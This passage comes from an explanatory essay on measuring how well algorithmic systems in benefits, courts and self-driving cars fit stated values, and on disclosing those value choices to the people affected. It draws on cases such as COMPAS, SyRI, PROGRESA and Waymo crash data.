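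Even a model's full records don't show mistakes that nobody looked for. In Amsterdam's first test, specialists rechecked only the applications that Smart Check had flagged, so the test gave good evidence about needless investigations but weak evidence about missed problems. An agency can measure missed problems by thoroughly checking a random sample of all claims. The DWP does this for its main benefits, but Schofield told MPs that it has no such programme for advances. The department can therefore count the requests it refused, but it does not know exactly how many fraudulent ones it paid.

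## Ways to measure value alignment

Anyone judging how well a system fits a set of values has to state the values first, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, and then choose a way to measure the fit. The four main ways need very different information:

| Measure | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal score | A model of everything that could happen, with a number for how good or bad each change is | A comparison of two rules before anyone uses them | Whatever the model leaves out |
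| Implied values | A record of decisions, and an experiment showing whom the programme helps | The weights that would justify the decisions | What officials knew and intended |
| Agreement | Judgments from a chosen group of people | How often the system and those people agree | Whether those people are right |
| Outcomes by group | Reliable counts of harm and a fair comparison | Who is better or worse off | Rare harms and harms that nobody records |

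### A formal score

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate a definition by Sierra and colleagues of how well a rule, such as "always drive slowly", fits a value, such as safety. The evaluator first lists the states a car can be in and every path the rule allows through them. Each step along a path gets a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse the new state is than the previous one. If a₁ is the average of these numbers along the first path, a₂ the average along the second, and so on for N paths, the score is

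D = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N.

In their example, a car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0. A car that drives fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. Barez and Torr do not list the four paths behind that figure, so a reader cannot check it, but a smaller example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the fast car has only two possible paths:

| Path | Changes | Average |
|---|---|---|
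| Safe, unsafe, accident | −0.2 and −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Safe, unsafe, safe | −0.2 and +0.2 | 0 |

The definition gives every path equal weight, so the score is −0.15. If the accident path has a 1% chance of happening, weighting the paths by their probabilities gives −0.003. Barez and Torr assume equal chances for simplicity and suggest adding probabilities later. Without probabilities, a car that almost never crashes gets the same score as one that often does, if both could take the same paths.

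Even with probabilities, the two changes in the safe-unsafe-safe path would cancel out. A car that passed a cyclist dangerously every day without hitting anyone would score 0, the same as a car that always waited. Averaging also understates harm on long trips. If the car takes 100 uneventful steps before the same accident, the path's average is −0.006 instead of −0.3. The score measures change, so a household that stays homeless gets the same 0 as one that stays housed. An evaluator could avoid these results by also scoring how long people spend in each state.

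For several people, the formula takes a simple average. Suppose a quick overtake is worth +0.3 to each passenger and −0.5 to a cyclist. With one passenger, the average is −0.1, so the overtake counts as misaligned. With three passengers, the average is +0.1, so it counts as aligned, even though the danger to the cyclist is the same. Some people would accept that result, but others would want to protect the person at greatest risk. Barez and Torr acknowledge that the way preferences are combined can greatly affect the score.

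They also acknowledge that nobody can list every path in a realistic world. If each step has three possible results, 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion paths. They have not tested the score on real data, and the numbers for each change still need a source, such as a survey. The formula is most useful for comparing simple rules in a simulation, because developers have to write down which value they mean and whose preferences they are counting. Developers who disagree about the result can then identify which number they disagree on.

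### Values implied by decisions

Researchers can also start with decisions officials have already made and work out which values would justify them. A threshold for detention, for example, implies a relative weight for two errors, wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) applies similar reasoning to aid programmes. It estimates welfare weights, which show how much a benefit to one person counts under a policy relative to the same benefit to another.

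An agency might put a household first in the queue because aid would help it more, so a household's place does not reveal its welfare weight, which is how much the agency values each unit of benefit to it. Suppose aid is worth 20 units to household A and 10 to household B. If the agency ranks them equally, it values each unit of benefit to A half as much as a unit to B. If it ranks A slightly higher, A's weight could still be only a little over half of B's. A group can therefore get priority despite having a lower welfare weight.

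In the model, the value of helping a household is its welfare weight multiplied by the total benefit, which combines gains in consumption, health and schooling with a fixed amount for giving any aid. An algorithm then searches for the weights that best reproduce the official ranking.

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme begun in 1997 that gave poor households cash if they kept up school attendance or visits to the doctor. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. The team used this experiment to estimate how much different households gained, and analysed 6,642 households with both young and school-age children.

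The official ranking gave indigenous households 47% higher priority than similar non-indigenous households. But indigenous households' consumption also rose more, enough that the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower for them than for other households. Equal welfare weights would have given them about four times the priority of similar households.

Officials may not have known who would gain most, so the lower implied weight for indigenous households does not show that officials cared less about them. Björkegren and colleagues claim only to find values consistent with a policy, which officials can compare with what they intended. The lower weight disappeared when the government changed the ranking formula in 2003.

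The team also surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021 and compared their stated values with those implied by the original ranking. The weights for different types of household were mostly similar, but the values placed on children's health differed more. Respondents valued preventing a young child's sick day at about 34% of a person's daily consumption, while the ranking was consistent with at most 2%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the survey took place more than 20 years after the programme began. Still, the study compares a policy with public opinion on the same scale, which few evaluations do.

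The method can also show what different values would produce. A programme designed only to improve schooling would have favoured richer households and cut missed school from 0.168 to 0.140 days per child a month. One designed only to improve health would have cut young children's sick days from 0.637 to 0.567 a month. Officials who say they value both equally could use such figures to see what they would give up with each choice.

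The results depend on which outcomes and characteristics the researchers include. If a ranking favours one race and the researchers leave race out of the analysis, the favouritism may look like a preference about income. They also need a large experiment that covers people the programme would normally exclude. To apply the method to Universal Credit reviews, the Department for Work and Pensions would have to choose some claims to review at random and record how the reviews affected claimants' debts and wellbeing as well as the department's savings.

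### Agreement with people's judgments

Counting how often a system makes the same decision as people is much easier, but the percentage can be misleading. In Dane County's control group, the judge's decision matched the matrix's recommendation 70% of the time. Two people who chose at random, one releasing 64% of defendants and the other 75%, would agree 57% of the time, so most of that agreement could be due to chance. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, since people often answer the same moral question differently on another day.

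People also disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of the public would house a family first and 40% would house a sick single adult first. A system that always chooses the family agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. One that randomly chooses the family 60% of the time reproduces the public's division, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators of generative AI should record the whole distribution of answers instead of a single verdict, and compares models' answers with those of people in different countries. Recording the distribution is a good way to describe a divided public, but reproducing it is a poor way to allocate flats, because families in identical circumstances would get different decisions by chance.

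Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, show how much the result depends on whose judgments an evaluator chooses. They asked eight language models to decide which of two homeless households should get long-term transitional housing, with the other getting an emergency shelter. In an earlier experiment, 458 members of the public had made the same choice for the same ten pairs of households, drawn from records in St. Louis, Missouri. Some participants favoured households at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured those at lower risk.

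The models behaved much like these people. Their priorities varied from pair to pair when they had only the household data. With only the risk predictions, each model was consistent: seven favoured lower-risk households and one favoured higher-risk ones. From these results alone, an evaluator might have concluded that the models were well aligned with the public.

The team then used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the data private, they ran two small models, from Llama and DeepSeek, on their own computers. The models compared many pairs of households, and an algorithm turned the choices into a ranking. The team did this twice with each model and compared the rankings with the official vulnerability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

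| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and official score, each run | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and official score, each run | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the agency used. That alone would disqualify these two models, whatever values one holds. Both were small models from 2024, so the figures are not evidence about the much stronger models available in late 2026. An agency could test a newer model the same way by running it twice on the same households.

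The low agreement with the official score is harder to interpret. The team treated each choice as a judgment about who was more vulnerable, but the question in the prompt was which household to prioritise for housing. A model could sensibly give housing to whoever would benefit most and still disagree with a vulnerability score.

Caseworkers' decisions provide a third standard. Among single adults, the official score ranked a household that received intensive housing help above one that did not about 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama. For families and young people, neither did much better than chance. Pokharel and colleagues note that caseworkers' decisions also depend on which homes are available. Still, a model that matched the official score perfectly would often have disagreed with the caseworkers, and an evaluator would have to decide which to treat as correct.

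### Outcomes by group

Crash records show what happens to people on the road, whatever the car's designers intended. Waymo compares its driverless cars with what human drivers would be expected to do over the same distance in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are the crashes in which someone was hurt:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
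|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. They suggest that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all benefited, so the overall improvement did not leave any of these groups worse off. Chance alone cannot explain the reduction for cyclists. For a count of nine crashes, the plausible range is about 4 to 17, and even 17 would be a reduction of 74%.

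The human figures include an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the expected number of cyclist crashes falls from 65 to about 44, but that still leaves a reduction of about 80%, so the adjustment doesn't explain the advantage. Underreporting may differ between cities, which makes the comparison less precise than the figures in the table make it look.

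Outside evidence also comes from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study, *Rise of the machines*, covered crashes serious enough to report to the police. Researchers read descriptions of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, so their figure also depends partly on judgment.

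Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), and it was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, based on a small sample. Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for crashes with injuries. A resident who wants fewer injuries and one who wants fewer crashes of any kind could therefore rate the company quite differently.

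Deaths are much harder to measure because they are rare. Suppose human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the probability of no deaths in m hundred million miles would be e^(−1.09m). To claim with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse, a company needs enough death-free miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

m = ln(20) / 1.09 ≈ 2.75, or about 275 million miles.

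Waymo's total mileage would fall just short of that even if nobody had died. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If one road death in 50 were a cyclist's, showing the same for cyclists would take nearly 14 billion miles without a cyclist's death. A regulator who waited for proof about each group's deaths would wait many years, and the company would probably change the software in that time.

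This is partly why Britain has not set a numerical safety target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Besides the shortage of data from small trials, the Department for Transport pointed out that risk varies between types of road, that local figures are sparse and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a car.

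The last point is a good reason not to make a collision target a condition of authorisation. The shortage of data is a weaker reason to avoid targets altogether, because it depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose a pilot of 100 cars covers five million miles in a year. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would be expected to have about 19 injury crashes over that distance, so a reduction as large as Waymo's would be visible within a year. The transport secretary must report on the fleet's safety every year anyway, and could judge it against a provisional target for injuries, with separate figures for cyclists and pedestrians.

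Crash counts leave out cyclists who were frightened but not hit, and anyone who stopped cycling as a result. A regulator would have to survey the people affected to learn about these harms.

### Does the number measure the value?

A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from fields such as psychology, where researchers cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Jacobs and Wallach applied it to the fairness of algorithms. A measure can be consistent without being valid. Two clerks who count the arrests in the same file will get the same total, but that total may be a poor measure of crime.

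Johnson suggests checking whether a result seems reasonable, matches other results, contains anomalies and fits the evaluator's hypothesis. The formal score does not seem reasonable, because it gives the same mark to a car that endangers a cyclist every day and a car that never does. Waymo's figures are consistent with other results, since another research team also found a large reduction using a different definition of a crash.

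Waymo's figures would be a poor measure of whether its cars meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard, because they compare the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo explains that it wants to measure the effect on current road safety, and that nobody has reliable counts of the miles driven by sober, attentive people. The comparison does suit the British law's other aim of making roads safer overall.

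Researchers often don't say what they want to measure. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) reviewed 281 papers on aligning language systems with social expectations, found by searching the abstracts of 37,260 English-language papers published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language-processing research. Annotators labelled the desired system behaviour in each paper, and their most common label was "underspecified".

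The annotators chose these labels from titles and abstracts, so some papers may explain their aims in the main text. But the reviewers also closely read the papers on values, morality and culture, and found that many used these terms loosely. Papers often didn't say whose judgments mattered or why. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as satisfying preferences, usually by training on people's ratings of answers. A rating shows which answer someone liked better, but they may have liked it for its politeness, accuracy or length.

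Dönmez and Falenska recommend stating the desired behaviour separately from the value behind it, and naming the people whose judgments count. They also advise researchers who measure only preferences not to call them "human values" without justification. The review covers language systems, but its advice applies equally to systems used in courts and cars. A defendant learns very little from "the system reflects public values", but someone could check and dispute a specific claim such as "in a survey of 500 county residents, most thought a missed hearing did less harm than a week in jail".

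### One score or several

The case for a single score is that officials eventually have to choose one system. If a city chooses between a system with better error rates for women and one with lower costs, its choice implies a weight for each, even if nobody writes the weights down. Publishing a single formula makes those weights visible. It also makes it harder for a company to report only its most flattering results.

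A long list of measures can also mislead by producing false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. An auditor who uses many measures therefore needs to decide in advance which failures would matter and how large they would have to be.

The case for separate measures is that an average can hide who is made worse off by an improvement, as when extra passengers outweighed the danger to the cyclist. Some fairness measures also conflict mathematically, so a high overall score may only mean that the designer gave little weight to the ones the system failed. Separate measures also sometimes make weights unnecessary. If a car is safer than human drivers for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and its own passengers, evaluators can conclude that it is safer without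 deciding how much each group's safety counts.

No single score could work for everyone, because people with different values would weigh the same facts differently. A score for a stated set of values held by stated people is possible, but it should come with the separate results, and with limits on the harm to any one group that good results elsewhere cannot offset. Officials can then work out how far the weights would have to change to reverse the decision. Suppose a benefits agency is comparing two ways of choosing claims to review, with these results per 1,000 claims:

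| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless reviews | 60 | 90 |
| Missed overpayments | 30 | 24 |
| Missed underpayments | 20 | 14 |

Method B causes 30 more needless reviews but misses six fewer overpayments and six fewer underpayments. If a needless review counts as one unit of harm, B is better only if one missed overpayment and one missed underpayment together count as more than five units. Claimants and taxpayers can both understand this condition, though they may disagree about whether it holds.

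## How value choices are disclosed to the people they affect

A claimant can dispute how an agency weighs needless reviews against missed errors only if the agency reveals the weights it chose. An explanation of one decision does not reveal them. Suppose a council writes to a woman that it is reviewing her claim because she reported less income than her employer did. She can check both figures and point out a mistake. But if the council has misjudged how many honest people it should put through reviews, the letter does not give her the information she needs to challenge that judgment.

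The two kinds of information are also useful in different places. An appeals officer can correct the woman's income but cannot change the threshold for everyone. Councillors can change the threshold, but they should not be settling her income. To let people challenge the policy, the council has to state what the model predicts, how bad it considers each kind of error, where it set the threshold, who made these choices and what they rejected. An invented council might publish this:

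> We use a computer model to help choose which housing benefit claims to review. It estimates the chance that we are paying someone at least £500 a year too much or too little. If that chance is 20% or more, a member of staff asks for documents, and we keep paying you during the review. Using 20% means we count a missed error as four times as bad as a needless review. The council's elected benefits committee chose this threshold in March 2026. Our claimants' panel wanted 33%, which would mean counting a missed error as twice as bad, but the committee refused because it expected us to miss about 150 more errors a year. The committee also rejected a model that looked only for overpayments, and it banned the use of nationality and neighbourhood. Last year we reviewed 1,000 of 10,000 claims and found nothing wrong in 650 of them. From random checks, we estimate that we missed errors in about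 270 other claims. Among people whose claims were correct, we reviewed 9% of disabled people and 6% of others, and we do not yet know why. You can ask why we chose your claim, correct our records, or ask the committee to change the threshold when it reconsiders it in March 2027.

The notice leaves out the model's formula, which few claimants could use, but gives them several grounds to object, including the gap for disabled people. A real council might struggle to produce the figure for missed errors. The Department for Work and Pensions doesn't have that figure for its advances model.

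### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report in which COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

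Eric Loomis lost his challenge to his sentence in the Wisconsin Supreme Court (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016). The court noted that his COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, including his number of past arrests, so he could have corrected any mistakes in them. The sentencing judge had seen no more of COMPAS than Loomis had, and said the sentence would have been the same without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that the sentence would not have been challenged if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS.

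The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also include a warning to the judge that the company has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

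Checking the answers would catch a wrong arrest count, but it would not show how much each arrest adds to the score. A judge also cannot learn from the warnings how far to discount the score. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with other men. They could not settle how COMPAS used gender because the method was secret. The court still approved the use of gender on the ground that it made the scores more accurate, so it accepted a value judgment without knowing exactly what that judgment was.

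Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), so it has not settled the question nationally.

### European courts and the right to an explanation

The District Court of The Hague took a stricter view of secrecy in February 2020. The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) let agencies combine records on work, benefits, taxes and other matters to flag people for possible fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The government also did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

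Civil rights groups sued, and the court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Without more information, the court could not verify that the intrusion was justified, or rule out discrimination in the poor neighbourhoods where agencies had used the system. Secrecy weakened the government's case because the government had to justify the intrusion, whereas it had weakened Loomis's case because he had to show that the scores had made his sentencing unfair. The cases involved different rights and kinds of decision, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which side has to prove its case when outsiders cannot see the model.

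The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people extra rights when an automated decision seriously affects them. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. It rejected the argument that only the organisation using the score makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a benefits score could count as an automated decision if staff almost always follow it.

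In the next case, an operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated credit assessment has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, clear enough for the person to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret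 must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

This is a much stronger right than Loomis had, but it mainly covers how the company turned one person's data into a result. CK could argue that the "principles" include the reason for setting the threshold where it was, or the company's view of which error is worse. The court did not decide whether they do.

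### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act goes further because some of its duties apply before anyone complains. It classes many systems as high-risk, including ones that public bodies use to decide on benefits, that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, and that help judges apply the law. Four duties matter most to the people affected:

- Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain.
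- The public body must register its use of the system in an EU database, normally with a summary of what the assessment found.
- It must tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help staff make them.
- A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers decisions that staff make on the basis of a score.

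These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, that postponed the rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Claimants and defendants therefore cannot rely on these duties yet.

Even then, agencies will have no express duty to publish their thresholds or the relative weight they give to different errors, although a good assessment would discuss both. Police will register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Self-driving cars remain almost entirely under vehicle-approval law.

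### Who can use a public register

Britain has a similar scheme without legal force. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part for specialists. Organisations filling in the template are asked what alternatives they considered, so they can disclose rejected options, but they are not asked which error they think is worse. Central government departments must publish records as a matter of policy. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that only 33 records had appeared by that January.

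The number of records in a register does not show whether anyone can use them. The Dutch national register is meant for citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors, and many Dutch cities also have registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examined one city's entry for Avola, software that applies welfare law to help caseworkers decide who qualifies. The study's eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from the ombudsman's office, which handles complaints about the city, and two from civil society groups.

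According to the entry, the city had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry did not include the findings. The civil society participants could not tell who had taken part in the assessments, or whether the assessments still applied to the current version. When the researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment, they found that the city did not track error rates. Staff had written that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

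The participants also wanted to know different things. The civil society groups asked how the software worked and what happened to complaints. The ombudsman's staff cared more about how a decision had affected a claimant, and one staff member said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". A freedom of information request might produce more information, but the civil society participants expected experts like themselves to make one, not claimants. Rotterdam's auditors had found in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

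The study included no claimants, so it cannot show what they would do with a better entry. Its accounts of how things could go wrong, such as an ombudsman who cannot answer a complaint, are the researchers' hypothetical scenarios. De Troya and colleagues also cite research in which keeping a register made agencies take stock of their own systems and risks, which is useful even if no citizen reads the entry. But a register can mislead the people who do read it, as Amsterdam's outdated claims about Smart Check could.

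### The case for secrecy

Agencies and companies usually defend secrecy by saying that people who know how a score works may game it, and that competitors may copy it, which would give companies less reason to build good tools. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both can happen but argue that these risks justify much less secrecy than officials claim.

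Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the score is an imperfect stand-in for what the agency cares about and people can easily change an input to improve their score without becoming more deserving. A defendant cannot change his age or past convictions, so publishing the PSA's points carries little risk. If he attends every hearing because missed hearings add points, he is doing what the court wants. A benefit fraudster who learned that a model flags new bank accounts could use an old one, so an agency has a better reason to keep that input secret.

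The trade secret argument against disclosure is weak when a government pays for a custom tool, because the contract already covers the development cost. It is stronger for a product like COMPAS, which a company sells to many customers. Even then, a court can let a defendant's lawyer and expert examine the formula under an order not to share it.

Cofone and Strandburg also suspect that secrecy often serves the people who ask for it. Agencies and their suppliers are supposed to act for the public, but they may prefer to hide careless work or choices that suit them. Under the proposed remedy, agencies would first disclose how decisions and errors are distributed among groups, since neither fraudsters nor competitors can exploit those figures. If a system makes far more of one kind of error than the other, or if its errors fall more heavily on one group, the agency would have to justify the pattern.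 If it could not, it would have to disclose more. An agency with no error figures might have to stop using the system.

Not everyone would see everything. For the invented council, the proposal might work like this:

| Audience | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | The target, threshold, error costs, and errors by group |
| A person under review | The facts that led to the review |
| An independent auditor or regulator | The inputs, weights and training data, in confidence |
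| A court | Whatever the case requires, under a protective order if necessary |

This would have helped Loomis, because COMPAS's unequal errors in Broward County would have given him a reason to demand the weights that he could not get. But auditors and regulators can have interests of their own, especially if the agency pays them, so the public figures need to be detailed enough for others to find problems that an auditor has missed.

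The trigger would also go off often, because even an honestly designed score will usually have unequal error rates when groups have different base rates, as the fairness proofs show. That is acceptable if unequal errors only oblige an agency to explain itself, which is how Cofone and Strandburg would use them. Their argument is weaker where they treat equal error rates as a reasonable sign that a system is unbiased. If arrest records are biased, equal error rates measured against them prove little.

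A regulator would also have to define a lopsided error pattern, because counts and rates can show opposite imbalances. Suppose a model screens 1,000 claims, 30 of which contain an error, and flags 21 of those 30 along with 97 of the 970 correct claims. It makes more needless flags (97) than missed errors (9), but it misses 30% of the incorrect claims and flags only 10% of the correct ones. Unless the regulator chose the measure in advance, an agency could pick whichever one made its system look more cautious.

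### How judges reacted to explanations

The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The hypothetical 22-year-old charged with theft in New Orleans could be told that if he were 23, the matrix would recommend release under supervision instead of a detention hearing.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested such explanations on eight judges in two American states who already used the PSA. The judges thought aloud as they decided what to do with fictional defendants. They first saw the PSA's recommendation, then a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would each have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

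At first, the judges mistook the changes for new facts. One wanted to know what the extra pending charge was, although there was none. Once they understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they ignored the list and kept to their original decisions. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, including advice on how to use the list when a defendant was close to an age cutoff, but the result was the same. Only one judge described a use for the list, saying that if a small change moved the recommendation by several steps, they would start to question the PSA itself.

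Eight judges interviewed for about an hour each cannot represent all American courts, but their reactions were very consistent. In a real case, their initial mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction that does not exist.

The judges were also right that the defendant is 22. The explanation shows something about the matrix, which a judge deciding one case cannot rewrite. It would be more useful to the local officials who can, and to a defence lawyer, who could see which entries in a client's record matter most and check those for mistakes.

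### Disclosure to people on the road

A pedestrian gets no written notice when a self-driving car fails to slow down for her, and she may not know whose software was driving it. She can learn what to expect only by watching how such cars behave or by reading records that companies and governments publish.

The fifth of Britain's draft safety principles is predictable behaviour, which includes signalling clearly and driving in a way that other people understand. A car that brakes early gives a pedestrian time to see that it is going to stop and act accordingly. But a car can be predictable without being considerate, for example if it always passes cyclists too closely.

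The gaming argument also applies to driving, since some people might take advantage of a predictable car by stepping out in front of it. Secrecy would not help much, because anyone can learn how the cars react by watching them.

The Department for Transport left explainability out of the draft principles because it considers the subject "best dealt with elsewhere". Respondents to its call for evidence had named transparent decision-making among the qualities they expected specifically of self-driving vehicles. The department has a reasonable case, since the principles are mainly for testing how a car drives, and a good explanation does not make a dangerous manoeuvre safe. An explanation could even do harm, as Yacoby and colleagues cite research in which explanations that misrepresented how an algorithm worked still increased people's trust in it.

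Someone injured by a car still needs to find out why it happened. The department also left cooperation with investigations out of the principles. It expects other parts of the law, including powers to demand data and an independent investigation function, to cover this. How much an injured pedestrian can learn will therefore depend on detailed rules that the government was still developing in June 2026.

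Under the UN regulation, manufacturers must set out a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, with evidence for each claim. The approval authority examines it, but the British draft does not require the manufacturer to publish it. A public version could leave out the code and still state how much room the car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist, how often it leaves less, and how long it will wait behind one. Cyclists could then compare the passing distance with the Highway Code's 1.5 metres. Publication would reveal little to competitors, who could measure most of this by following the car.

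Incident data can show whether the car's driving matches those claims. In Britain, the transport secretary's yearly report could include such data. In the United States, NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies must file, though companies can ask it to withhold their descriptions of what happened, as Tesla has often done. Outside researchers need such descriptions, as IIHS did for its study of Waymo. A cyclist who wants to complain about a close pass that caused no crash needs the company or the regulator to keep the car's recording.

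### Does disclosure help people object?

None of these studies measured whether people who receive more information are more likely to get a decision overturned. An agency could find out by sending a more detailed letter to a random half of the people it reviews, then comparing how many in each half ask for a correction and how many succeed.

The individual cases are discouraging. Loomis saw his scores and the answers behind them but still lost his case. CK won a final ruling in Austria in 2019, but in 2025 the courts were still deciding what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her about a refused contract worth €10 a month. Few people would persist that long. Even a perfect explanation would have left Robodebt's victims with the burden of proof.

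Organisations have made more use of the available information than individuals have. Journalists tested Smart Check, which they could do because Amsterdam was open about it, and South African campaigners challenged the published rules for the grant. The groups that sued over SyRI won largely because the government would not disclose enough. An ombudsman or a claimants' group can also find repeated mistakes by comparing many cases, which a person who has only their own letter cannot do.

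Claimants still need somewhere to object to the policy itself. Unless the committee must reconsider the threshold on a set date, claimants would learn from the invented council's notice exactly what they disagreed with but have no way to change it.
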